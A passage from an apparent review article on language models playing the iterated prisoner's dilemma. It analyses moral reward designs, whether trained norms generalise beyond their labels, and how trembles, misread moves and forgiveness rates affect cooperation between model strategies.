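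The partner was either a program playing tit-for-tat or a second model that was learning at the same time. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes. An episode started from a random record of a previous round, continued for five rounds against tit-for-tat or three against the other learner, and ended with one update of the weights. The researchers ran each kind of training with five random seeds and compared four rewards:

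| Reward | Points for the model's move |
|---|---|
| Game payoff | The model's own payoff in the round |
| Penalty | −3 for defecting if the partner's last move was C, otherwise 0 |
| Sum | Both players' payoffs in the round, added together |
| Payoff plus penalty | The model's own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the partner's last move was C |

The penalty stands for deontological ethics, the view that actions should be judged by rules, and the sum stands for utilitarianism, the view that they should be judged by everyone's total welfare. Under all four rewards, any answer other than the two labels scored −6.

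### What each reward favours in a single round

Suppose that only the current round's reward counts. With these payoffs, the game payoff favours defection by 1 point whatever the partner does.

The players' joint payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating instead of defecting always adds 2 points to the joint payoff.

The penalty depends on the partner's previous move, which is included in the prompt. If the partner cooperated, defecting loses 3 points. If the partner defected, either move scores zero. Adding the game payoff breaks this tie in favour of defection, and it reduces the net penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated from 3 points to 2.

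| Reward | After the partner's C | After the partner's D | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | D by 1 | D by 1 | Always defect |
| Sum | C by 2 | C by 2 | Always cooperate |
| Penalty | C by 3 | No difference | Any that always cooperates after the partner's C |
| Payoff plus penalty | C by 2 | D by 1 | Tit-for-tat |

A model can maximise three of the four rewards by giving the same answer every time, without reading the partner's last move. To maximise the fourth, payoff plus penalty, it must take that move into account, so only this reward directly teaches reciprocity.

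The penalty alone is compatible with always cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Forgiver, which all cooperate whenever the partner has just cooperated. Grim and win-stay, lose-shift both incur the penalty when they defect again after exploiting a cooperator.

In the combined reward, the penalty has to exceed the gain from defecting, which is 1 point here. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, the gain would be 10 points, and a penalty of 3 would no longer prevent defection. A designer who writes a moral rule into a reward therefore has to rescale the penalty for each game.

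### Why the selfish learner defected against tit-for-tat

The model trained on game payoffs learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. Defection is a poor reply to tit-for-tat if later rounds count, though Tennant and colleagues describe this result as a classic Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat whenever the chance of another round is above 1/3. Over five rounds that start with tit-for-tat cooperating, always cooperating earns 15 points and always defecting earns 8.

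The training method explains the result. The reward formula for each round contains only that round's payoffs. The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in a Hugging Face library. According to the documentation, the library's *PPO Trainer* takes a single score for each pair of prompt and answer and assigns credit only to the tokens in that answer. Each round was a separate prompt and answer, so when tit-for-tat retaliated, the lower payoff reduced the score of the model's next answer but not the score of the original defection.

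The model therefore played repeated rounds, but it was trained on each round as a separate game. Because its reward did not include later rounds, retaliation could not have taught it to cooperate, even though tit-for-tat retaliates after every defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by contrast, the reward did include later rounds, but cooperation collapsed because the partner retaliated too weakly.

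The design makes the moral rewards easier to interpret. Since no later payoff could make cooperation worthwhile, any cooperation came from the moral part of the reward or from tendencies the model already had.

### How the trained models played

Against tit-for-tat, the model trained on the sum learned to cooperate, as the derivation predicts. The model trained on payoff plus penalty learned not to defect on cooperators, but it cooperated and defected about equally often overall. Two tit-for-tat players would produce the same pattern. They cooperate throughout if the starting record shows mutual cooperation, defect throughout if it shows mutual defection, and alternate if only one player defected. Half of all moves are therefore cooperative when the four possible starting records are equally likely.

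The penalty-trained model almost never defected on a cooperator, but during training it came to prefer cooperation in general, which its reward did not require. One possible reason is that its prompts rarely included a defection. If a model always cooperates with tit-for-tat, a defection can appear only in the first two prompts of an episode, while the random starting record still has an influence, so on average one prompt in five includes one. The same weights also produce the answers to both kinds of prompt, so training that makes "action1" more probable after cooperation may make it more probable after defection too, and the moral reward does nothing to prevent this.

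The researchers tested the penalty-trained model with new labels and a partner that moved at random. It mostly defected after its partner defected, so it now looked like a reciprocator. However, training had never rewarded retaliation more than cooperation, so the retaliation must have come from somewhere else. The model may have reverted to Gemma's original way of answering once the familiar labels were gone. Hugging Face's trainer also subtracts points when a model's answers drift from those of the original model, and after a defection this deduction was the only part of the score that could differ between the two moves.

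Tennant and colleagues, like Affonso, sort a model's moves by its partner's last move but not by the model's own last move, so their results can't show exactly which reciprocal strategy the model learned.

When two models learned at the same time, the results for the game payoff and the penalty stayed similar, but models trained on the sum or on payoff plus penalty defected slightly more. Cooperating gives a higher sum against any partner, so the change of partner should not have affected the models trained on the sum. Learning may have been noisier, because each update used three rounds instead of five and the other model kept changing.

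### Replacing a selfish strategy

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on game payoffs for 500 episodes, then on the penalty or the sum for another 500. They call this unlearning, meaning a change in the model's priorities, not the erasure of its knowledge. Both moral rewards made the selfish model more cooperative, whether it played against tit-for-tat or another learner. By the end of training, it cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward from the start, but those models had trained on that reward for twice as many episodes.

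The paper reports that the retrained models played much like the purely moral ones at test. It also reports that every model trained on anything other than a purely moral reward broke the moral standards more. Both can be true only if the remaining difference was small.

The random starting records probably helped. Tit-for-tat soon defects in every round against a selfish model, and the penalty applies only when the partner's last move was cooperative. Without those records, a fully selfish model would hardly ever have incurred the penalty. The sum avoids this problem because it scores cooperation higher in every round. With either reward, the model still has to cooperate occasionally to learn that cooperation scores better.

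### Four other games

The next question was whether the trained strategies would carry over to other games. The prompts had the same format as before but different payoffs:

- In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, but defecting is safer.
- In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.
- In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to make matching choices, but they disagree about which choice is better.
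- In defective coordination, the players have to defect to achieve the highest joint payoff.

The test measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward a player could have earned and the reward it earned. The penalty-trained model had very little regret by its own standard in every game. The model trained on the sum did better than the others on joint payoffs in most games, but it did poorly in the defective coordination game. It cooperated almost all the time, regardless of the payoffs or what its partner had done.

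The rule against defecting on a cooperator is easier to transfer than the rule to maximise the joint payoff, because it refers only to the partner's last move. A model can follow it in any game without reading the payoffs. Maximising the joint payoff requires reading them, and the models failed to transfer this rule. Each model played much the same way in all five games, which suggests that it was responding to the labels and the last move and largely ignoring the payoffs.

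This is unsurprising, because the model did not need to read the payoffs during training. In a run against tit-for-tat, all of the about 5,000 prompts contained the same four numbers, so a model that had learned to choose the action with the highest total would have received the same rewards as one that had learned to choose the cooperative action.

An and Du (2025) make a related criticism in *MoralReason*, arguing that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model has learned a general moral framework.

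### A norm or a habit tied to labels

In the tests with other games, "action3" stood for cooperation and "action4" for defection. The trained patterns carried over to these labels, so the models had not simply memorised the text "action1". However, cooperation still had the lower number, so a model that had learned to prefer the lower-numbered action would also have passed.

The models no longer played as they had been trained to when the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" now stood for defection. The payoff table in the prompt gave all the information needed to work out the swap. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a meaning for each label and could not reason about the labels in reverse.

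They also gave the models three unrelated prompts that asked for an action but contained no payoffs. The models often followed the same pattern as in the dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. Tennant and colleagues regard these choices as consistent with the learned moral values. But without payoffs, nothing makes "action1" more cooperative than "action2", so the choices are also evidence of a habit.

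| Test | Result | Does a general norm explain it? | Does a label habit explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels in the same order | Pattern kept | Yes | Yes, if the habit follows the order or the numbers |
| Original labels with meanings swapped | Pattern changed | No | Yes |
| Other payoffs | Much the same play in every game | For the penalty, but not for the sum | Yes |
| Unrelated prompts without payoffs | Pattern often kept | No | Yes |

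The habit can still depend on the partner's moves. A model could learn to answer "action1" after "action1" and "action2" after "action2", which is tit-for-tat as long as the labels keep their meaning. Such a model would retaliate and reward cooperation correctly in thousands of rounds, then do the opposite of what its designers intended when a new prompt listed the options differently. Prompted models' play can also change with the wording, but here the training itself attached the behaviour to particular words.

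The researchers repeated the training against tit-for-tat with the labels reversed from the beginning, and the model learned in much the same way. This rules out the possibility that training worked only because Gemma already favoured one of the labels. The result could still depend on the labels, because each model was trained with only one assignment. Changing both the labels and the payoffs from prompt to prompt would remove the shortcut of relying on a fixed label.

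Training a model on the sum of both players' payoffs also leaves it open to exploitation, as it did in Trust-and-Split. Better labels would not fix this, because against a partner who always defects, the model gets a reward of 4 for being exploited and only 2 for mutual defection.

### Moral rewards in larger models

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and 27B. The models again played against a tit-for-tat partner. One reward was the model's game payoff plus a moral score for its action. Another replaced the action score with Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of the model's moral reasoning.

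The 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the action score had little to change. In one set of runs, the action score applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. After training, cooperation was 97.6% with the action score and 98.3% with the reasoning score, compared with about 95% to 96% with random rewards.

Like the penalty-trained model above, a model that nearly always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner encounters few defections, so this training can't teach it when to retaliate. To teach that part of reciprocity, researchers would need partners that defect, or starting records that contain defections.

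The training did have effects outside the game. With either moral reward, the largest model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about ethics fell from 78% to 66.5%, but it fell only to 77.5% when the reward was the game payoff alone. Singh checked that the model was still giving readable answers, so its judgments had changed. The 9-billion-parameter model improved slightly, from 81% to about 83%, and Llama stayed at about 63%. However, moral training made the largest model less likely to abandon ethical choices when a prompt gave it an unscrupulous persona. Only one of the three models lost accuracy, but its results suggest that a moral reward can change moral judgments outside the game even when it barely changes play.

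### Examples calculated from a moral utility

Researchers can train a model by showing it correct answers instead of scoring its own attempts. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a one-round, sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player moves first, and the other sees that move before choosing. A player is equally likely to have either role, so a strategy consists of an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. The two replies show whether the player reciprocates, and there is no later round in which reciprocating could benefit the player.

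The researchers calculated the answers from a utility function that economists call *homo moralis*:

utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff, given beliefs about the partner + κ × own expected payoff if the partner used the same strategy

The second part, weighted by κ, represents Immanuel Kant's idea that people should follow rules they could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues used κ = 0.5 for a moral version of GPT-4o and κ = 0 for a purely self-interested one.

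Each version trained on 400 examples with different payoffs between 0 and 100. Each example contained a description of the game, a step-by-step calculation and the best strategy. The calculations assumed that the partner opens with cooperation 33% of the time, cooperates after cooperation 28% of the time and cooperates after defection 11% of the time. These are the average rates that people in an earlier experiment expected of their partners. The researchers selected 80% of the examples so that the best strategy would differ from that of players with other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality.

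### Why this utility usually favours reciprocity

When a player with κ = 0.5 opens with cooperation, its reply to defection does not affect the moral part of its utility, because no first mover would defect if everyone used its strategy. Defecting in reply raises the selfish part, since P is higher than S, so the player retaliates out of self-interest.

The reply to cooperation affects both parts. If everyone replied with cooperation, each player would earn R in either role. If everyone replied with defection, each would earn S as first mover and T as second. The moral part therefore favours cooperating when 2R is more than T + S. The selfish part favours defecting, which earns an extra T − R whenever the partner opens with cooperation. If p is the probability that the partner does so, the player should reply to cooperation with cooperation when:

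2R − (T + S) > p × (T − R)

With the assumed p of 0.33, this holds in four of the six payoff settings the researchers tested. With T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10, for example, the left side is 30 and the right side is about 8. In those four settings, the best strategy is to cooperate first and then copy the partner. Like payoff plus penalty, this utility combines a moral reason to return cooperation with a selfish reason to punish defection.

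Asking what would happen if everyone followed the same rule does not favour reciprocity in every dilemma. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, players who take turns exploiting each other each earn 100 (T + S) over two rounds, while players who always cooperate each earn 90 (2R). A player who asks this question then has a moral reason to defect on a cooperator.

### What changed from GPT-4o

The researchers asked each model for its strategy 50 times in every payoff setting. The table gives average cooperation over the six settings, with results from the earlier experiment on 112 people for comparison.

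| Player | Opening move | After the partner's C | After the partner's D |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o trained on self-interest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o trained on the moral utility | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reciprocated more strongly than most people. Moral training slightly reduced its average reciprocity, and self-interested training removed it completely.

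The moral training mainly made the model's reciprocity depend on the payoffs. The original GPT-4o returned cooperation at least 90% of the time in every setting. The moral version did so every time in five settings, but only 32% of the time in the one where 2R is less than T + S. It also cooperated after 38% of defections there, compared with none in the other settings. Lu and colleagues conclude that it responds to the moral logic of the payoffs rather than cooperating blindly.

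The formula only partly supports this conclusion. With T = 90, R = 55, P = 20 and S = 10, the left side of the inequality is 10 and the right side is 11.6, so defecting is slightly better than cooperating in reply to cooperation. The moral version nevertheless always cooperated. Its stated belief that 90% of partners would open with cooperation raises the right side to 31.5, which makes defection clearly better. The model seems to have learned roughly when to stop returning cooperation, without reproducing the calculation.

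The self-interested version shows a similar problem. It always opened with cooperation, although this was the best opening in only one of the six settings under the beliefs used in training. The researchers suggest this happened because the examples they selected included many dilemmas in which a selfish player should open with cooperation. The model may have copied the most common answer without learning when it applied.

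These examples specified a reply to every defection, whereas the penalty used to train Gemma left that reply open. Unlike Gemma's training, they also varied the payoffs, which could explain why the moral version of GPT-4o responded to payoffs and Gemma did not. But GPT-4o is also far more capable and learned from written calculations, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

### Prompts and other games

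Lu and colleagues also described the two motives in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Both the self-interested and the moral description led to high rates of cooperation, with much less sensitivity to payoffs than the two utilities imply. The descriptions included no formula or worked examples, so more detailed instructions might have worked better. Even without such a description, two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved almost exactly like self-interested players in the dilemma. A model may therefore behave as if it had a utility without being fine-tuned on one.

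Training on the dilemma did not reliably teach GPT-4o to pursue the same goal in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get very little if the other refuses. The most unequal offer gave the responder 15 points, compared with 10 for refusing, so a self-interested responder should accept it. The original GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, but the version trained on selfish examples from the dilemma never did. In the trust game, that version returned money to the investor 55% of the time, although keeping it would have earned more.

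The moral version also departed from its theory. Lu and colleagues explain that a player with this utility would propose an unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer, but the moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted 49% of unequal offers. From its choices in all three games, they estimated κ at 0.41, close to the intended 0.5 and far above the original model's 0.05. But they also estimated a strong dislike of earning more than the partner, which the training utility did not include. The original GPT-4o had a stronger dislike, so the training probably reduced it without removing it.

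Each of the three models also played one of two competing sellers who repeatedly set prices. In this game, the sellers cooperate by keeping prices high at customers' expense. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less than that. The moral version's prices changed least between the two prompts.

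The utility does not explain the moral version's low prices. A seller who imagines its competitor charging the same price should prefer a price above the competitive level, because both sellers would earn more. The utility counts only the seller's own profit and gives no weight to customers. The moral version may have learned a broader idea of moral behaviour from examples that mentioned only two players and their points.

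## Mistaken and misread moves

A reciprocal player answers a defection with a defection, even if its partner did not mean to defect. One mistake between two such players can therefore do lasting damage, and the amount of damage depends on how they reply after a defection.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, have been cooperating. In round 3, A might tremble, playing D when it meant to play C. Or A might play C, but B misreads it as D.

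| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble: A plays | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Tremble: B plays | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| Misperception: A plays | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| Misperception: B plays | C | C | C | D | C | D |

After A defects by mistake, B copies that defection in the next round while A copies B's cooperation. They keep swapping moves every round until another mistake interrupts them, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

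The misperception produces the same moves as the tremble from round 4 onwards, but it leaves the players with records that disagree. After a tremble, A defected first in both records. After a misperception, A defected in round 3 in B's record, while in A's record B defected in round 4 for no reason, so each player's own defections look like fair retaliation. The repair in Murase and Baek's strategy depends on a player recognising its own mistake, which neither player can do after a misperception because neither record contains one.

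Zagorsky and colleagues model a case between mistaken and misread moves. A player makes a faulty move that changes both players' points, but does not notice the error. If the player defects by mistake, the partner responds to the defection, while the player carries on as if it had cooperated.

### Where a model's mistakes come from

In a typical experiment, a program keeps one record of the match and writes both players' prompts from it, so both receive the same facts. The program can add mistakes, called trembles, by reversing some moves before recording them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the program reverses each move of Google's Gemma 3 12B with a probability of 10%, and the other players see only the result. At that rate, a thirty-round match between two players would have about six reversed moves.

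Trembles also occur without anyone planning them. A model samples its answers, so one that cooperates with 98% probability will occasionally defect, and its partner can't tell this from a deliberate defection. The test software can create defections too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the software records a defection if it still can't parse a model's answer after one retry, so a badly formatted answer from a cooperative model looks like exploitation to its partner.

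A model misperceives a move when it misreads a correct prompt. At the lowest accuracy that Fontana and colleagues usually found, a model would misread about one fact in five. It might overlook a move in a long list or confuse its own moves with its partner's. If a player has just been exploited but confuses the moves and believes it was the exploiter, tit-for-tat and Forgiver cooperate when they should retaliate, while grim and win-stay, lose-shift defect either way.

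The layout of the prompt may affect how often a model misreads moves. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents the same history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. It compares how these changes affect matches between two models and matches against fixed programs. The effect could be larger between two models, because one model's misreading can provoke a response that appears in both players' records.

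### Long-run cooperation when mistakes are rare

Suppose two players use the same strategy in a very long match, and each makes the wrong move by mistake with a small probability ε in every round. Their long-run cooperation depends on what the strategy does after a one-sided defection (CD or DC) and after mutual defection (DD). The last column applies when the players never make the wrong move but occasionally misread their partner's last move.

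| Strategy | After CD | After DD | Cooperation with rare trembles | Cooperation with rare misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | DD | DD | About 0 | About 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | DD | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Forgiver | DC | CC | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DD | CC | Near 1 | Near 1 |

When two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, a tremble by either one starts an alternation in which they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. This happens with a probability of about 2ε per round. During alternation, both players cooperate if the one due to defect trembles, and both defect if the one due to cooperate trembles, each with a probability of about ε. A tremble by either player during mutual defection starts alternation again, with a probability of about 2ε.

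In the long run, changes in each direction must be equally frequent. Alternation therefore takes up 1/2 of the rounds, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection take up 1/4 each. Half of the moves during alternation are cooperative, so the overall share of cooperative moves is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this figure, because the mistakes that help restore cooperation become rarer too.

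Two Forgivers also alternate after a tremble, but they leave mutual defection at once. A tremble by either player during alternation therefore leads back to mutual cooperation, directly or after one round of mutual defection. Alternation begins and ends with the same probability, about 2ε, so it takes up half the match, and mutual cooperation takes up almost all of the rest. Total cooperation is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

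Misreadings are slightly worse for Forgiver. A player that has just defected cooperates next whatever it sees, so only the other player's misreading can end the alternation. Alternation then fills two thirds of the match, and half the moves in it are cooperative. Both players cooperate in the remaining third, so total cooperation is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

Two grim players leave mutual cooperation after one tremble and can return to it only if both tremble in the same round, which happens with probability ε², where ε is the tremble rate. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the round after a tremble and cooperate again in the next. At a tremble rate of 1%, they cooperate about 97% of the time.

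These shares describe long matches. When each player trembles 1% of the time, the first tremble comes after about fifty rounds on average, and more than four fifths of ten-round matches contain none. Grim can therefore look much more cooperative in a short match than it would in a long one.

Evolutionary theory gives a related reason to avoid unforgiving strategies. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, study populations where higher-scoring strategies spread, players are patient and mistaken moves are rare. They ask whether a strategy can repel an invasion of some fixed size, whatever mix of strategies invades. Win-stay, lose-shift can, but grim and other unforgiving strategies can't because they lose too much after mistakes.

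Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from mistakes, but an unconditional defector can still exploit it. With the standard payoffs and 1% trembles, the defector averages 2.99 points a round against it, slightly more than the 2.95 that another win-stay, lose-shift player earns.

### What trembles would do to the prompted models' strategies

The same method applies to the strategies that Pal and colleagues obtained by asking models for a move after each possible outcome. The next table gives calculated results for each strategy playing a copy of itself with the standard payoffs. Recovery time is the average number of rounds from a single tremble until mutual cooperation returns, counting the round of the tremble.

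| Model | Recovery time without another tremble | Cooperation with 1% trembles | Cooperation with 10% trembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3.9 rounds | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds | 96% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds | 87% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No recovery | 74% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | No recovery | 1% | 14% |

Randomness can help copies of GPT-5 return to cooperation after a tremble. In the next round, the exploited copy defects, and the copy that trembled cooperates with a probability of 54%. If it cooperates, the roles reverse and it becomes the exploited copy. If it defects, both copies have defected, and both then return to cooperation. The expected recovery time m therefore satisfies m = 1 + 0.54m + 0.46, which gives 3.2 rounds. Llama recovers mainly because the exploited copy still cooperates after 26% of one-sided defections.

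The calculated tournaments that Claude mostly won contained no trembles (mistaken moves). At a tremble rate of 1%, two copies of Claude's strategy, Forgiver, would cooperate less than two copies of Gemini's, but at 10% they would cooperate more. At the higher rate, one of the two players trembles about once every five rounds, which is too often for Gemini's strategy because it needs nine or ten rounds to recover. More frequent trembles barely change the share of time that Forgiver spends alternating.

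The calculations assume that the prompt shows one past round. With two rounds visible, two copies of Claude would fall into mutual defection before any alternation, because Claude tends to keep defecting after exploiting a partner. GPT-5 tends not to retaliate when a partner punishes its own defection, which could stop the cycle, so the one-round results may understate how well it recovers.

### How much forgiveness a player can afford

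Generous tit-for-tat also recovers from mistakes, but if it forgives too often, a selfish partner gains by defecting on purpose. Pal and colleagues credit the strategy to Per Molander and to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In a very long match without mistakes, two selfish plans set the limit on the probability of forgiveness, q:

| Partner's plan | The plan gains nothing if | Limit on q |
|---|---|---|
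| Alternate D and C | T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R | 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Always defect | qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R | (R − P)/(T − P) |

A partner that alternates earns T when it defects. In the next round it cooperates, earning R if the player forgives and S if not. Its total over the two rounds must not exceed the 2R it would have earned by cooperating in both. A partner that always defects earns T whenever the player forgives and P otherwise.

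The player can safely forgive a defection with a probability up to the smaller of the two limits. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the maximum is 1/3. At that rate, two copies of the player take three rounds on average to end a cycle of retaliation, and they cooperate about 97% of the time if each move has a 1% chance of being a mistake.

The maximum rate of forgiveness is lower in shorter matches. It falls to about 26% when the chance of another round is 90%, and to zero when that chance is 2/3, where ordinary tit-for-tat can only just sustain cooperation.

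The maximum also falls as the cost of cooperation rises. In the experiments where Pal and colleagues raised the cost x from 0 to 10, both limits equal 1 − x/10. The next table compares this value with how often Llama cooperated after a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

| Cost x | Maximum safe forgiveness | Llama's forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
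| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 40% | 34% |
| 7 | 30% | 36% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% |
| 9 | 10% | 34% |

Llama forgave less than the maximum at costs up to 6 and more at costs of 7 or more, where a consistent player would have become stricter. The comparison is approximate because the formula assumes the same rate of forgiveness after mutual defection, and Llama's rate was usually higher in that case.

### Matches with random players

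In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compete with ten programmed strategies. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and higher-scoring strategies became more common from one phase to the next. The researchers prompted the models to seek the highest total score and gave them a record of up to twenty past moves. In one tournament, they kept reintroducing a player that chose its moves at random, so that selection could not remove it.

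The next table shows how often the models cooperated after being exploited (pCD) and after exploiting their partner (pDC). In all three tournaments, each round had a 10% chance of being the last.

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini, pCD | GPT-4o mini, pDC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pCD | Gemini 2.5 Flash, pDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.5% | 33.3% | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| Random player kept in | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
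| Three language models, one program and a random player | 47.3% | 32.3% | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Both models forgave more when the random player persisted, which Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute to the noisy environment. They also conclude that Gemini learned to forgive random defections while still exploiting partners who cooperated after it defected.

The design makes learning of this kind unlikely. The models' weights did not change, and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so a model could respond only to the current partner's moves. Random players were also no more common overall in the tournament where the researchers kept returning them than in the ordinary one. Counting each player once per phase, each tournament had six random players.

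Other opponents' appearances differed more between the tournaments. A program that tries to identify its partner's strategy and rarely forgives appeared 24 times in the ordinary tournament and 15 times in the other. Generous tit-for-tat appeared 10 times in the ordinary tournament and 15 times in the other. The models may have forgiven more there because they met more partners willing to resume cooperation. Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers ran each tournament only once.

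The tournament between language models supports the idea that the opponents matter. GPT-4o mini forgave 47.3% of one-sided defections there, three times its rate in the ordinary tournament, although the chance of another round was the same in both. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which played only in the tournament between language models, forgave 62.6%. Either rate, if applied to every partner, would be well above the safe maximum of about 26%. But the rates are averages over many histories, so a model could forgive a usually cooperative partner often and a persistent defector rarely.

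A random player is a poor substitute for a partner who makes mistakes, because it never responds to retaliation or forgiveness. A reciprocal partner that defects by mistake will return to cooperation if given the chance. To test forgiveness properly, an experimenter has to use a partner that responds and reverse individual moves it makes.

### Strategies that models write in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, reversed individual moves in matches between programs whose strategies language models had written in advance. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe whole strategies in words, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and GPT-4o then turned the descriptions into programs. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude and type of prompt. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs,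 and in some matches each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

The table shows the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies by the same model played each other, first without reversed moves and then with them.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the game | 3.00 → 2.62 | 2.99 → 2.07 |
| The same, followed by self-criticism and revision | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.86 → 2.05 |
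| A practical story, such as a trade negotiation | 2.82 → 2.74 | 2.64 → 2.51 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable, since even two players who always mean to cooperate would average only 2.89 points at this error rate. Paired with a copy of itself, Forgiver would average 2.65; win-stay, lose-shift, 2.60; tit-for-tat, 2.25; and grim, 1.37. With the plain description, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies did about as well as win-stay, lose-shift, while Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat.

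Willis and colleagues somewhat overestimate mutual defection when they infer from Claude's payoffs that about half of all rounds ended that way. With 10% of moves reversed, the players must make different moves in at least 18% of rounds, even if they always intend the same move. Those rounds average 2.5 points per player, so an overall average of 2.07 allows at most about 42% mutual defection.

Unlike GPT-4o's strategies, many of Claude's compared the two players' running totals, which could have prolonged retaliation. One accidental defection against a cooperator puts the players 5 points apart, and the gap remains even if both then cooperate for hundreds of rounds. A strategy that retaliates while it is behind would keep defecting until it caught up.

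The story prompt reduced the damage. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood accidental aggression better in a practical setting. This could be right, but the strategies from that prompt also cooperated less successfully when there were no errors and differed less between attitudes, so the prompt may have changed more than Claude's recognition of accidents.

The researchers also simulated selection. They started with populations of twelve players, four of each attitude, and repeatedly replaced a random player with a copy of another, usually a high-scoring one, until only one attitude remained. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the simulation with four later models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. The percentages below show how often the aggressive attitude took over, averaged over the three prompts.

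| Model | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% |

Errors made aggressive takeovers more common for every combination of model and prompt. But none of the averages exceeded the 33% expected by chance, so the errors mostly removed the disadvantage of aggression without giving it an advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression because a defection is no longer clear evidence of bad intent.

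Zúñiga Bolívar measures resistance to errors by how often the cooperative attitude takes over. Errors reduced this by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The measure also ignores the neutral attitude, even though Claude's neutral strategies under the plain description cooperated almost all the time when there were no errors. Errors increased aggressive takeovers by 17 points for the newer Claude and 12 for the older one, which suggests that the newer model copes worse. Neither comparison is good evidence that newer models cope better with mistakes.

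### Mistakes and trained models

Neither Piche and colleagues nor Tennant and colleagues report how quickly a trained language model recovers from an isolated mistake, so any estimate must be inferred from the strategy the model learned.

Piche and colleagues trained players for the prisoner's dilemma that earned high payoffs in self-play, but these payoffs do not rule out the cycles of retaliation expected of tit-for-tat. The players averaged 2.96 points a round, which adds up to 0.4 points less than full cooperation over a ten-round match. If an accident in a random round makes the players take turns defecting until the match ends, each loses 2.75 points on average. One such accident in every seven matches would explain the whole shortfall, but so would more frequent accidents that the players repaired quickly.

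Tennant and colleagues started their models from random records, which gave them practice at situations that follow a mistake. But with the reward for payoff plus penalty, this practice trained the models to retaliate rather than restore cooperation. A model that learned the rule perfectly would, in the long run, cooperate with a copy of itself half the time, as tit-for-tat does.

The penalty-trained model generally prefers to cooperate, which should let it recover almost at once from a mistaken or misread move but also leave it open to exploitation. That preference did not persist when the labels changed, so new wording might also remove the model's ability to recover.

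Adding trembles, or reversed moves, during training would give steady cooperators practice at responding to defections, and a reward that includes later rounds could then favour responses that restore cooperation. Sampling already provides some of this practice, but less as the model's choices become more certain.

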